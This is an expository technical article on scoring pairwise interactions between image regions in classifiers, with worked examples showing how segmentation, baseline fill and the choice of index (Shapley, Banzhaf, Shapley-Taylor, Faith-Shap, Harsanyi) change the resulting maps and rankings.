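# Scoring interactions between image regions in classifiers, and why the resulting maps are unstable

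## What a pairwise interaction score measures

A pairwise interaction score measures how much two parts of an image jointly change a classifier's output, beyond the sum of what each part changes alone. Researchers score many pairs and draw the highest-scoring few over the image to explain why the classifier gave the label it did. Each score depends on choices such as how to divide the image and what to put in place of a missing part, so different choices can produce a different map.

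An image classifier is a function, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a raw number, called a logit, for each possible class, such as "dog" or "cat". A final step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Interaction methods usually explain the logit of a single class. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) assume a class logit in *How does this interaction affect me?*, the paper behind the interaction detector Archipelago, as do Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) in *H-Sets*.

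The interaction score for two regions depends on which output is used, because it compares their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a dog-or-not classifier starts at a logit of 0, where the probability of "dog" is 0.50. Two regions each add 2 to the logit, and together they add 4, so their interaction on the logit scale is zero. On the probability scale, each region alone raises the output to 0.88, a gain of 0.38, while both together raise it to 0.98, a gain of 0.48. The joint gain is about 0.28 less than the sum of the separate gains, only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

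### What one number per region leaves out

An attribution map gives each region of an image a single number, and analysts usually display these numbers as a heat map. A region is any part of the image that the analysis treats as one unit. It can be a pixel, a square patch, or a superpixel, which is a connected group of similar pixels found by a segmentation algorithm.

To measure what a region contributes, the analyst removes it and fills the gap with other content, called the baseline, because a classifier cannot accept an image with missing pixels. The baseline may be black, a blur, or a fill sampled from other images. Tsang and colleagues want it to be neutral, so that it conveys an "absence of signal". A masked image keeps the original content of some regions and replaces the rest with the baseline. The value of a set of regions $S$, written $v(S)$, is the classifier's output on the masked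 image that keeps only $S$, minus its output on the baseline alone. The empty set therefore has a value of zero.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has just two regions, an ear and a muzzle, and three classifiers respond to it as shown in the table below. The last column gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that many attribution maps are based on. It averages what a region contributes over the situations in which it could be added to the others. With two regions, a region can only be added first or second, and both cases count equally.

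| Classifier | Ear alone | Muzzle alone | Both | Shapley value of each region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the evidence | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Needs both regions | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Needs either region | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

All three classifiers get the same map. A reader who sees a 2 on the ear and a 2 on the muzzle cannot tell whether the ear is evidence on its own, is evidence only together with the muzzle, or duplicates the muzzle's evidence. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) presents the duplicate case as a formal proposition, with two identical models in place of two regions. Each model is worth 1 alone, the two together are still worth 1, and each receives a Shapley value of 1/2.

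Other single-number maps have the same problem in different cases. An occlusion map scores a region by how far the output falls when the baseline replaces only that region. For the classifier that needs both regions, covering either one lowers the logit by 4. The same would happen if each region independently added 4 to the logit, so those two classifiers have the same occlusion map. For the classifier that needs either region, covering one doesn't change the logit, so the map assigns zero to both of the image's regions.

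The map has too few numbers to represent every combination of regions. Two regions have three values that can vary freely (ear alone, muzzle alone, and both together), but the map contains only two numbers. With $n$ regions, there are $2^n - 1$ values and only $n$ numbers. Pairwise scores recover some of the missing information, but far from all of it when $n$ is larger.

### The pairwise difference

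Suppose that the ear alone raises the "dog" logit by 1.0, the muzzle alone raises it by 1.5, and the two together raise it by 4.0. Separate effects would account for 2.5. The remainder is the interaction:

$$4.0 - 1.0 - 1.5 = 1.5$$

The interaction score is 1.5 whichever region is added first. The ear adds 1.0 by itself and 2.5 when the muzzle is already present, a difference of 1.5. The muzzle adds 1.5 by itself and 3.0 when the ear is already present, which is the same difference.

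If the two regions together raise the logit by only 1.5, with the other numbers unchanged, the difference becomes $1.5 - 1.0 - 1.5 = -1.0$. The regions now duplicate each other, though not equally, since the ear adds nothing to the muzzle while the muzzle still adds 0.5 to the ear. The score doesn't show this asymmetry because the difference is −1.0 whichever region comes first. For the three classifiers in the table, the differences are 0, 4 and −4, so the pair score separates the cases that the Shapley map merged.

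Real images have more than two regions, and the others have to be either present or absent while the analyst tests a pair. The set of other regions that are present is the context. For regions $i$ and $j$ in context $S$, the pairwise difference is

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, read this expression as what $j$ adds when $i$ is present minus what $j$ adds when $i$ is absent. The last term, $v(S)$, is zero when the context is empty, so it did not appear in the ear-and-muzzle sums.

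The score for a pair of regions can change sign depending on which other regions are present. Suppose the example also includes a patch of fur, and the values are 2.0 for fur alone, 3.5 for fur and ear, 4.0 for fur and muzzle, and 5.0 for all three. With the fur present, the score for ear and muzzle is $5.0 - 3.5 - 4.0 + 2.0 = -0.5$. The ear and muzzle reinforced each other on an empty background, with a score of 1.5, but partly duplicate each other once the fur is there. Both scores are correct, even though they describe the same classifier, photograph and two regions.

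In game-theoretic terms, the regions are players and a set of regions is a coalition. Grabisch and Roubens argued in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999) that comparing what two players earn together with what they earn separately is not enough, because one also has to look at what happens when the two join other coalitions. With 10 regions, each of the 45 pairs has 256 possible contexts, and the number per pair doubles with each added region. An interaction index combines a pair's differences over many contexts into one score, usually by a weighted average. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) follows the usual reading, in which a positive index means synergy and a negative one means redundancy.

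### Additive and non-additive functions

The pairwise difference is a test for a more general property. A function contains a non-additive interaction among a set of variables if nobody can write it as a sum of parts that each leave out one of those variables. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, spell out what it means for a pair to have no interaction:

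$$f(x) = f_{\setminus i}(x) + f_{\setminus j}(x),$$

where the first part does not depend on $x_i$ and the second does not depend on $x_j$. Each part may be as complicated as one likes in the variables it does use.

If the formula holds, the first part has the same value whether or not region $i$ is present, so its four terms in the difference cancel. The second part cancels in the same way for region $j$. A nonzero difference in even one context therefore proves that the function is non-additive in that pair. In Tsang and colleagues' geometric picture of the empty-context case, the four outputs are heights above the corners of a rectangle. A flat plane passes through all four points exactly when the difference is zero, and the size of the difference measures how far the points depart from a plane.

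Conversely, a zero difference in every context shows only that the function has no interaction between the two regions *on the masked images*, where each region is either wholly itself or wholly baseline. The regions may still interact on other images. Tsang and colleagues give $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ as an example of an interaction without multiplication, and it meets the formal definition. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose both inputs equal 1. With a baseline of −1 for each input, the four outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the difference is 2. With a baseline of 0, the outputs are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the difference is 0. So for the same function and input, the measured interaction depends on the baseline, even without estimation error.

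Interaction concerns how the inputs behave within the model, and the standard example is a product such as $3x_1x_2$. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) stresses that this is different from correlation between the inputs. For example, a dog's left and right ears nearly always appear together in photographs, but a classifier that just adds up the evidence from each has no interaction between them.

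Nor does it follow that variables interact as a group because they all influence the output. In an example from Liu and colleagues,

$$\pi^{x_0x_1} + \log(x_1 + x_2 + x_4),$$

the variables $x_0$ and $x_1$ interact, and so do $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$. The set of all four is a spurious interaction. The function is already a sum of two parts, and no term ties $x_0$ to $x_2$ or $x_4$.

### Three regions, and the top-k map

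An interaction among three regions normally affects the scores of pairs too. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the three-way difference is the change in a pair's difference when the third region is added to the context. If that change is not zero, the pair's difference must be nonzero with the third region, without it, or both.

In the example with the fur, the ear-and-muzzle difference went from 1.5 to −0.5, so the three-way difference is −2.0.

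A pairwise index can miss an interaction among three inputs. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) study the parity of three on-off inputs, a function that returns 1 when an odd number of them are on. If random draws replace the missing inputs, the average output is 1/2 whenever any input is missing, so no pair has any effect without the third. One family of indices, which includes the Shapley-Taylor index, gives every pair a score of zero in this case. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/4 or −1/4 because it also counts the context in which the third input is present. Parity is an extreme case, and the proof does not show how often trained image classifiers come close to it.

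Pair scores are also harder to draw than a heat map because each score belongs to two places. An image cut into a 14-by-14 grid has 196 patches and 19,110 pairs, far too many to show. The usual solution is a top-$k$ map, which shows only the $k$ highest-ranked pairs, for instance as lines between patches or as patches in matching colours. The map omits all other pairs, including pairs that score almost as high as the last one shown.

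### Where the idea came from

Statisticians studied interactions long before neural networks existed. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, begin their timeline in 1843 with the agricultural work of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at Rothamsted in England. Lawes and Gilbert used factorial designs, experiments that include every combination of the factors under study. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher argued that only such designs yield information about interactions, and he developed the two-way analysis of variance, which detects interactions from differences between group averages. The four masked images used to compute a pairwise difference form a small factorial experiment whose two factors are whether the ear is present and whether the muzzle is present. In work from 2003 and 2006, researchers began to use mixed partial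 derivatives to extract interactions from fitted prediction models, including small neural networks.

Game theorists came to the subject separately. Grabisch and Roubens wrote in 1999 that, as far as they knew, nobody in cooperative game theory had considered interaction before. Fujimoto and colleagues later credited Guillermo Owen with a first index for pairs, which Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered some twenty years later. Grabisch and Roubens contributed axioms from which such indices follow. They require that the index be linear in the game, that a player who always adds just their own worth have no interaction with anyone, and that renaming the players not change the scores. The indices were at first used mainly in decision-making with several criteria, where the criteria were the "players".

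Research on interactions came late to image classifiers. The 2021 survey by Tsang and colleagues found only "limited works" on interpreting interactions in them, and two of the methods it lists, MADEX and Archipelago, came from the survey's first author and his collaborators. Both used superpixels because testing individual pixels was impractically slow. Five years later, Mehrotra and colleagues still describe earlier interaction methods for images as computationally demanding, coarse, intractable at full resolution or in violation of basic axioms. They are introducing a competing method, so some of this criticism is promotional, but the computational demands are real. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and an analyst may need to test each pair in more than one context.

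## Dividing the image into regions and removing them

The number of pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of regions, so an analyst first has to decide how finely to divide the image. The 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image form the 1.26 billion pairs mentioned earlier, while a 14-by-14 grid of patches forms 19,110 and 50 superpixels form only 1,225. Scoring every pair in the empty context alone takes one masked image for each pair, one for each single region and one with nothing kept, which comes to 1,276 images for 50 superpixels. A computer that classifies 1,000 images a second would need under two seconds for the superpixels, about 20 seconds for the patch grid and two weeks for the pixels.

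Scoring single pixels takes a lot of computation. Changing one pixel is also unlikely to affect the prediction much, because the information in an image lies mostly in relations among many pixels, as Pihlgren and Främling (2024) point out in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality...*. Larger regions produce larger effects, but their borders then influence the scores.

### Ways of cutting up an image

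The simplest division is a grid of equal squares, drawn regardless of what the image shows. A grid is a natural choice for a vision transformer because this type of network already cuts the image into square patches before processing it. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 image gives a 14-by-14 grid.

Superpixel algorithms use the colours of the image instead. SLIC, short for simple linear iterative clustering, is the one that Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) introduced in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*. The analyst chooses the number of superpixels, $k$, and the algorithm spreads $k$ centres over the image at a spacing of $S = \sqrt{N/k}$, where $N$ is the number of pixels. For 49 superpixels in a 224-by-224 image, the spacing is 32 pixels. Each centre moves slightly, to the spot with the weakest edge in its immediate surroundings, and each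 pixel then joins the nearest centre within reach. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, give the distance as

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance in the image plane, and $m$ sets how much position counts. A large $m$ gives compact, blocky superpixels, while a small $m$ lets them follow colour edges. Each centre then moves to the average colour and position of its pixels. The algorithm repeats the last two steps until the centres barely move, and finally attaches stray pixels to a neighbouring superpixel.

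*Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking* (Vedaldi and Soatto, 2008) introduced quickshift, which groups pixels without using centres. It treats each pixel as a point with colour and position coordinates and estimates how densely other points surround it. It then links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density, and the links form trees. According to the documentation of VLFeat, a computer vision library, cutting every link longer than a chosen threshold splits the trees into superpixels. The analyst cannot set the number of superpixels directly. LIME, a widely used explanation method that fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs on masked images, uses quickshift by default.

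Segment Anything, a neural network that Meta released in 2023, was trained on a very large collection of example masks to outline objects. Given a point in an image, it proposes masks that contain the point, often at several sizes, such as a dog's ear, its head and the whole dog. To cover an entire image, the software runs the network on a grid of points and discards uncertain masks and near-duplicates. The remaining masks may still overlap or leave parts of the image uncovered, so the analyst has to decide how to assign shared pixels and what to do with uncovered ones.

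### How the borders affect the scores

Suppose a classifier adds 4 to the "dog" logit only if a complete muzzle is visible. A region that covers the whole muzzle has an effect of 4 by itself. If a patch border splits the muzzle, each half adds 0 alone and both add 4 together, so the two halves have an interaction of 4. The score is correct for those two regions, but the interaction exists only because the border splits the muzzle. An object that spans many patches can produce many such pairs, which can take up places on a top-$k$ map that would otherwise go to pairs linking different objects.

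Regions that are too large hide interactions between the parts inside them. In the earlier example, the ear was worth 1.0, the muzzle 1.5 and both together 4.0, so their interaction was 1.5. If a single region covers the whole head, it has a value of 4.0, and that interaction no longer appears in the scores.

Merging regions also changes their interaction scores with other regions. With the values given earlier for the patch of fur, the interaction in the empty context is $3.5 - 1.0 - 2.0 = 0.5$ between the ear and the fur, and $4.0 - 1.5 - 2.0 = 0.5$ between the muzzle and the fur. The regions in each pair reinforce each other. When the ear and muzzle are merged into a single head region, however, its interaction with the fur is $5.0 - 4.0 - 2.0 = -1.0$, which is interpreted as redundancy. The sign changes because the merged head's score includes the three-way difference of −2.0, which the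 separate scores for the ear and muzzle leave out.

A superpixel may not match an object. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) shows example images in which SLIC and Felzenszwalb, an older edge-based algorithm, cut a person into pieces along strong edges. Based on these examples, the paper warns that such cuts might make an explanation misleading. It proposes grouping pixels by the classifier's internal activations instead.

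Two studies measured how much the division matters, although both scored single regions rather than pairs. Schallner and colleagues trained a network to detect malaria parasites in blood smear images and ran LIME with several superpixel algorithms. On 85 correctly classified images of infected cells, they compared the region that LIME ranked highest with the area that people had marked as relevant, using the Jaccard coefficient (the size of the shared area divided by the size of the combined area). Quickshift averaged 0.52 with its default settings and 0.89 after tuning. Tuned SLIC averaged 0.96, and Compact-Watershed, which produces small, even superpixels, scored highest at 0.98. The comparison favours the tuned versions because the tuning aimed to maximise this same coefficient. A good match with human markings also doesn't prove that the classifier used the marked area.

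Pihlgren and Främling compared explanations with the classifier's own behaviour instead. They evaluated more than 300 combinations of segmentation, masking and scoring formula on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, which took close to a billion classifier runs. For segmentation, they compared a 7-by-7 grid with SLIC set to 49 superpixels. To measure an explanation's quality, they covered the image step by step, once starting from the least important pixels and once from the most important, and took the difference between the average class probabilities for the two orders. With several thousand random masks per image, four well-known scoring formulas scored between 24.0% and 25.8%. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the formula has little effect and that segmentation, which researchers rarely examine, has a significant one. The formula did matter with only 50 random masks, when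 two of the formulas scored 16.0% and the other two 6.8%.

### Regions built from shapes

In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (September 2026) proposed replacing patches and superpixels with shapes found in the image. They argue that the choice of unit deserves as much attention as the scoring rule, because Shapley values depend on which units are used as players.

Their method uses the Tree of Shapes, a decomposition from mathematical morphology, which is a branch of image analysis. For each brightness level, it separates the pixels darker than that level from the rest, finds the connected patches in both groups, and fills any holes in them. Any two of the resulting shapes are either separate or nested, so the shapes form a tree. MorphoSHAP labels each shape with one of eight sizes and one of six geometric types, such as circle or elongated. It then estimates a Shapley value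 for each shape from 1,024 masked images in which mid-grey replaces the absent shapes. An explanation can therefore be a sentence, such as "a large elongated structure and a small circular one support the prediction."

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP on five datasets and three networks. The insertion score tracks the class probability as the most important units are added one by one to an empty image, and higher is better. The deletion score tracks it as those units are removed from the full image, and lower is better. On ImageNet, MorphoSHAP scored 0.876 for insertion and 0.126 for deletion, compared with 0.736 and 0.223 for Shapley values on SLIC superpixels. The insertion gap was wider on the satellite images of EuroSAT, at 0.885 compared with 0.616. ShapBPT, which also arranges regions in a tree, had better deletion scores than MorphoSHAP on galaxy images and better insertion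 scores on a bird dataset.

The comparison favours methods with large regions. Each step in a method's curve corresponds to restoring one of that method's own regions, and a morphological shape can cover half the image. Restoring one such shape brings back far more evidence than restoring one superpixel out of 50, so part of the advantage may come from the size of the steps.

The authors did equalise the visible area in a user study, where 43 participants guessed the object from the part of the image that an explanation ranked highest. They were right in 89.7% of cases with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, a heat-map method based on the network's internal activations. When participants saw the heat maps side by side, they preferred MorphoSHAP's in 60.1% of trials. The authors expect MorphoSHAP to do worse when a classifier relies on fine texture.

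MorphoSHAP scores single shapes, and its regions would need care in a pairwise method. A masked image in MorphoSHAP keeps every pixel that belongs to at least one present shape. If shape $i$ lies inside shape $j$, adding $i$ when $j$ is already present changes nothing, so $v(S \cup \{i,j\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$. The pairwise difference then shrinks to

$$v(S) - v(S \cup \{i\}),$$

which is just the inner shape's own effect with the sign reversed. An inner shape that supports the class would therefore appear redundant with the outer one for any classifier whatsoever. MorphoSHAP limits overlap by discarding a shape that overlaps earlier ones by more than 50%, but some pixels still belong to several shapes. Overlapping Segment Anything masks cause the same artefact unless the analyst first gives each pixel to a single mask.

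### What goes in the gap

Once the regions are fixed, the analyst chooses what to fill the removed ones with. Black is an obvious choice. Mean colour is convenient because many networks subtract the average training colour from every image, so a mean-coloured pixel enters the network as zero. Pihlgren and Främling use this fill and fade it in towards the middle of each region, which avoids hard edges. Blurring a region removes fine detail but keeps colour and rough shape, so the classifier may still recognise a blurred lawn as grass.

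The analyst can also fill the missing area by sampling, either copying it from randomly chosen training images or drawing a colour from those already in the photograph. In inpainting, a generative model fills the area with plausible content based on the surroundings. The result looks natural, but the model may restore the object that the analyst wanted to remove.

With a vision transformer, the analyst can leave patches out instead of painting over them. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers that includes its position, and it can process any number of these lists. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose a fill colour, but a network trained only on all 196 patches may respond unusually to just a few.

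Each fill tests a different change to the image. With a black baseline, the analyst measures what happens when a region turns black. A region that is already black doesn't change, so its effect and its interactions with all other regions are zero, even if the classifier relies on it heavily. A white or grey baseline could give the same region a large score.

Masked images can also be very different from the training data. A classifier trained on whole photographs was not trained on images of two patches against a black background, so its output on such an image may be partly due to the mask. The problem is greatest in the empty context, where the baseline covers everything except the two tested regions, and smallest when only those two regions are masked.

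Prabhakaran and colleagues compared six fills for MorphoSHAP on ImageNet and EuroSAT:

| Fill | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of the image | 0.882 | 0.252 |
| Mid-grey | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| Random noise | 0.852 | 0.197 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.186 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 |
| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 |

Black fill gives the worst insertion and deletion scores, which the authors attribute mainly to unnatural masked images in the satellite data. The other fills rank differently on the two scores. Mean colour ranks first for insertion and fifth for deletion, while white ranks fourth for insertion and first for deletion. Because the same fill was used both to compute the explanation and to test it, a better score in the table could reflect a better explanation or an easier test.

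### PredDiff: averaging over plausible fills

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, replace the single baseline with an average over many fills. They build on an older method, prediction difference analysis, and add a score for interactions. Let $y$ and $z$ be the contents of the two regions and $x$ the rest of the image. To remove $y$, the analyst draws many possible contents $Y$ that could plausibly appear there given $x$, runs the classifier on each and averages the outputs. This is conditional sampling, because the fill depends on what remains visible. If $f$ is the classifier's output and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over fills, the interaction is

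$$f(x,y,z) - \mathbb{E}[f(x,Y,z)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x,y,Z)] + \mathbb{E}[f(x,Y,Z)].$$

This is the pairwise difference with all other regions present. Each pair needs only this one context, so the computation grows with the number of pairs times the number of fills.

The fills for both regions depend on $x$ alone. When the analyst removes the ear and leaves the muzzle visible, the muzzle does not affect the fill for the ear. The score is therefore zero whenever $f$ is additive in the two regions, as it should be in a test for interaction. Blücher and colleagues show that the Shapley interaction index loses this property under conditional sampling. The index compares many contexts, and the distribution of the fills changes between them, so an additive function can get a nonzero interaction just because its inputs are correlated.

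PredDiff has two versions of the score with opposite signs. The "shielded" joint effect is the formula above. The "raw" joint effect starts from the complete image, takes the change from removing both regions and subtracts the change from removing each one alone. In the first ear-and-muzzle example, removing both lowers the logit by 4.0, removing only the ear lowers it by 2.5, and removing only the muzzle lowers it by 3.0. The raw effect is $4.0 - 2.5 - 3.0 = -1.5$. Each single removal also removes the joint contribution of 1.5, so the subtraction counts it twice. A negative raw effect therefore means the regions reinforce each other.

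For classifiers, Blücher and colleagues average probabilities and then take logarithms before computing the differences. They use logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply in probability, so their logarithms add. They find that neither raw probabilities nor log-odds give zero for a classifier that has no interactions by their definition. The fills for the two regions must also be independent, so they draw two joint fills and swap one half between them. The swap produces slightly unnatural images, which they regard as a minor problem.

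Their first image experiment used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with 4-by-4-pixel patches and 600 fills. They took the most relevant patch in each digit and mapped its interaction with every other patch. The maps were sparse and highlighted neighbouring or visually related parts of the digit. On a separate random-forest classifier, they found that the maps looked similar to those from the Shapley interaction index, but had no systematic way to measure the agreement.

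The second experiment applied a VGG-16 network to photographs of birds, with SLIC superpixels as regions. For five randomly selected test images, Blücher and colleagues plotted the two most positive and two most negative raw effects for each of three reference superpixels. The largest interactions occurred between superpixels that were also individually important, and randomly chosen reference superpixels mostly had small interactions. Some strongly interacting superpixels were far apart in the image. The authors suggest these interactions could reflect more complex reasoning, but did not test this.

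Neither main image experiment used a learned conditional model. The fills for the digits came from random training images, regardless of the rest of the digit, and each fill for the birds was a single colour drawn from the photograph. A supplementary digit experiment did use a generative model, but the paper leaves the question of how the fill affects the results to future work. The image results therefore show that the score is practical to compute, but offer little evidence about conditional sampling.

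A better conditional model can also give misleading scores. If one ear of a dog is removed from a photograph, a good model paints an ear back in. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the ear gets a score near zero even if the classifier depends on it. That score is reasonable for an analyst who wants to know what the ear adds to the information in the rest of the image, but misleading for one who wants to know which pixels the classifier uses.

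### A constructed case: one pair, two signs

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a classifier's logit depends on the brightness of two regions, $a$ and $b$, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

$$f = 2a + 2b + 10ab.$$

This has the same form as the regression model with a product term that Tsang and colleagues use to introduce interactions in their survey. In the photograph, the first region is dark ($a = 0.2$) and the second is bright ($b = 0.8$). The logit is 3.6 for the complete image, and the table gives its value when only one region, or neither, keeps its original content.

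| Baseline | First only | Second only | Neither | Pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 2.4 | 6.6 | 4.5 | −0.9 |
| White (1) | 4.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

For a baseline of brightness $r$, the difference is $10(a - r)(b - r)$. Both regions are brighter than black and darker than white, so with either of those baselines the two factors have the same sign and the score is positive. With a mid-grey baseline the score is negative, because the first region is darker than the baseline and the second is brighter. An analyst would therefore report that the regions reinforce each other when using a black baseline, but that they are redundant when using a grey one.

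Averaging over fills does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose each fill is black or white with equal probability. If both regions get the same colour, the average logit with both regions removed is 7.0, and the difference is 1.6. If each region gets its colour independently, that average is 4.5, and the difference is −0.9.

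## Computing a score for each pair from masked images

A pair of regions has one pairwise difference for each context. That makes two in an image with three regions, but $2^{48}$, or about 281 trillion, in an image with 50 superpixels. The main interaction indices differ in how they weight contexts of different sizes, so two indices can rank the same pairs differently even when every value is exact.

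### Five interaction indices

The Harsanyi dividend uses only the empty context. For a set of regions $S$ of any size, it is

$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of regions in $S$. For a pair, this is the pairwise difference with no other region present. The dividend is the part of $v(S)$ that appears only when all regions of $S$ are present and that no smaller subset accounts for. Mathematicians also call it the Möbius transform. Adding up the dividends of a set and all its subsets gives back the set's value, so the full list of dividends describes how the classifier responds to every masked image.

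The other four indices average over many contexts. In their formulas, $n$ is the number of regions, $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ is the pairwise difference of regions $i$ and $j$ in context $S$, and the sum runs over all contexts without $i$ and $j$. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens derived from their axioms, is

$$\sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

The index is the average difference when we pick a context size from 0 to $n-2$, with every size equally likely, and then pick a random context of that size.

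The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight:

$$\frac{1}{2^{n-2}}\sum_{S}\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

This index is the average difference when each other region independently has a 50% chance of being present. Usually about half of those regions are present, so the index depends mainly on images that are about half covered. With 50 superpixels, about 97% of the contexts contain between 17 and 31 of the other 48 regions.

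Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed a rule that depends on the largest group the analyst wants to score. If that maximum is two, a single region gets its value alone, $v(\{i\})$, and a pair gets

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{S}\frac{\Delta_{ij}(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

This corresponds to putting all regions in a random order and using those that come before both $i$ and $j$ as the context. On average, this context contains a third of the other regions, compared with half for the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, so the Shapley-Taylor index gives more weight to images with few visible regions.

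Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a prediction problem. They look for one number per region and one per pair such that adding up the numbers for the visible regions and pairs comes as close as possible to the value of each masked image. The fit must be exact for the complete image and for the baseline alone. With a particular weighting of the remaining masked images, the best number for a pair is

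$$6\sum_{S}\frac{(|S|+1)!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{(n+1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S),$$

which gives most weight to contexts of middling size.

The indices also differ in how they count interactions among larger groups. Suppose a classifier responds only when a whole group of regions is visible, so that the group has a dividend of 1 and every other dividend is zero. The table shows how much of that dividend each index assigns to each pair in the group.

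| Index | Group of 3 | Group of 4 | Group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/256 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/45 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | 3/10 | 3/55 |

A group of ten regions has 45 pairs. Under the Shapley interaction index, their scores add up to 5, although the classifier's output changes by only 1.

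### A game with three regions

Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C, with the following values.

| Regions kept | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 4 | 9.5 |

In the empty context, the pairwise differences are

- AB: $6 - 3 - 1 = 2$
- AC: $3.5 - 3 - 3 = -2.5$
- BC: $4 - 1 - 3 = 0$

These are the Harsanyi dividends of the pairs. With the third region present, the differences are

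- AB, with C present: $9.5 - 3.5 - 4 + 3 = 5$
- AC, with B present: $9.5 - 6 - 4 + 1 = 0.5$
- BC, with A present: $9.5 - 6 - 3.5 + 3 = 3$

Each difference is 3 higher than before, so the three regions together have a dividend of 3. The Shapley interaction index weights the two contexts equally, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives two thirds of the weight to the empty context and one third to the other.

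| Pair | Harsanyi dividend | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| AC | −2.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| BC | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Order by magnitude | AC, AB, BC | AB, BC, AC | AB, AC, BC |

The three indices rank the pairs in three different orders. A map of only the top pair would show redundancy between A and C under dividends, but reinforcement between A and B under either of the other two indices. The pair BC has a dividend of zero but ranks second under the Shapley interaction index. All seven values are exact, so these differences don't come from noise or the choice of baseline.

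With three regions, the Banzhaf index and Faith-Shap also weight the two contexts equally, so they give the same pair scores as the Shapley interaction index. With four or more regions, all three can give different scores.

### Which scores add up to the output

The output to explain in this game is 9.5, the value of the complete image. Game theorists call an index efficient if its scores add up to the output being explained. Only two of the five indices are efficient when the analyst scores only single regions and pairs.

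| Index | Sum over single regions | Sum over pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 7 | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| Shapley interaction | 9.5 | 4 | 13.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 8.75 | 4 | 12.75 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 7 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Faith-Shap | 5.5 | 4 | 9.5 |

The dividends fall short of the output by 3 because the sum leaves out the three-way dividend. They add up to the output if the analyst includes groups of every size. For single regions, the Shapley interaction index is the Shapley value. Shapley values already add up to 9.5, so including the pair scores adds to that total.

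Analysts can correct this by subtracting half of each pair's score from the Shapley value of each region in the pair. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses a general version of this correction, called k-SII. In the example, the correction lowers the Shapley values of A, B and C from 3.75, 3 and 2.75 to 2.5, 0.5 and 2.5. These values and the pair scores then add up to 9.5. The correction does not change the pair scores or their ranking.

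Some software halves the pair score itself. The tree explainer in SHAP, a widely used library, returns a square table with two cells for each pair and puts half of the interaction in each cell. For the three-region game, the table would show 1.75 for AB instead of 3.5. Halving every pair doesn't change how the pairs rank, but it makes each pair look weaker next to the single regions on the table's diagonal, and it causes errors when someone compares scores from different programs. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) uses both conventions, with a factor of one half in its definition of the index but not in its formula for estimating the index.

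Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the missing efficiency makes the Shapley interaction index misleading. Their example is a function of three on-off inputs, in which each input adds 1 and all three together add a further $c$. They expect the three pairs to share $c$ equally, and the Shapley-Taylor index does give each pair $c/3$. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, or $3c/2$ in total. Subtracting half of the pair scores then leaves each single input with $1 - c/6$, which is negative for a large $c$ even though every input helps. (The paper prints $1 - c/3$, but with that figure the total would no longer match the output.)

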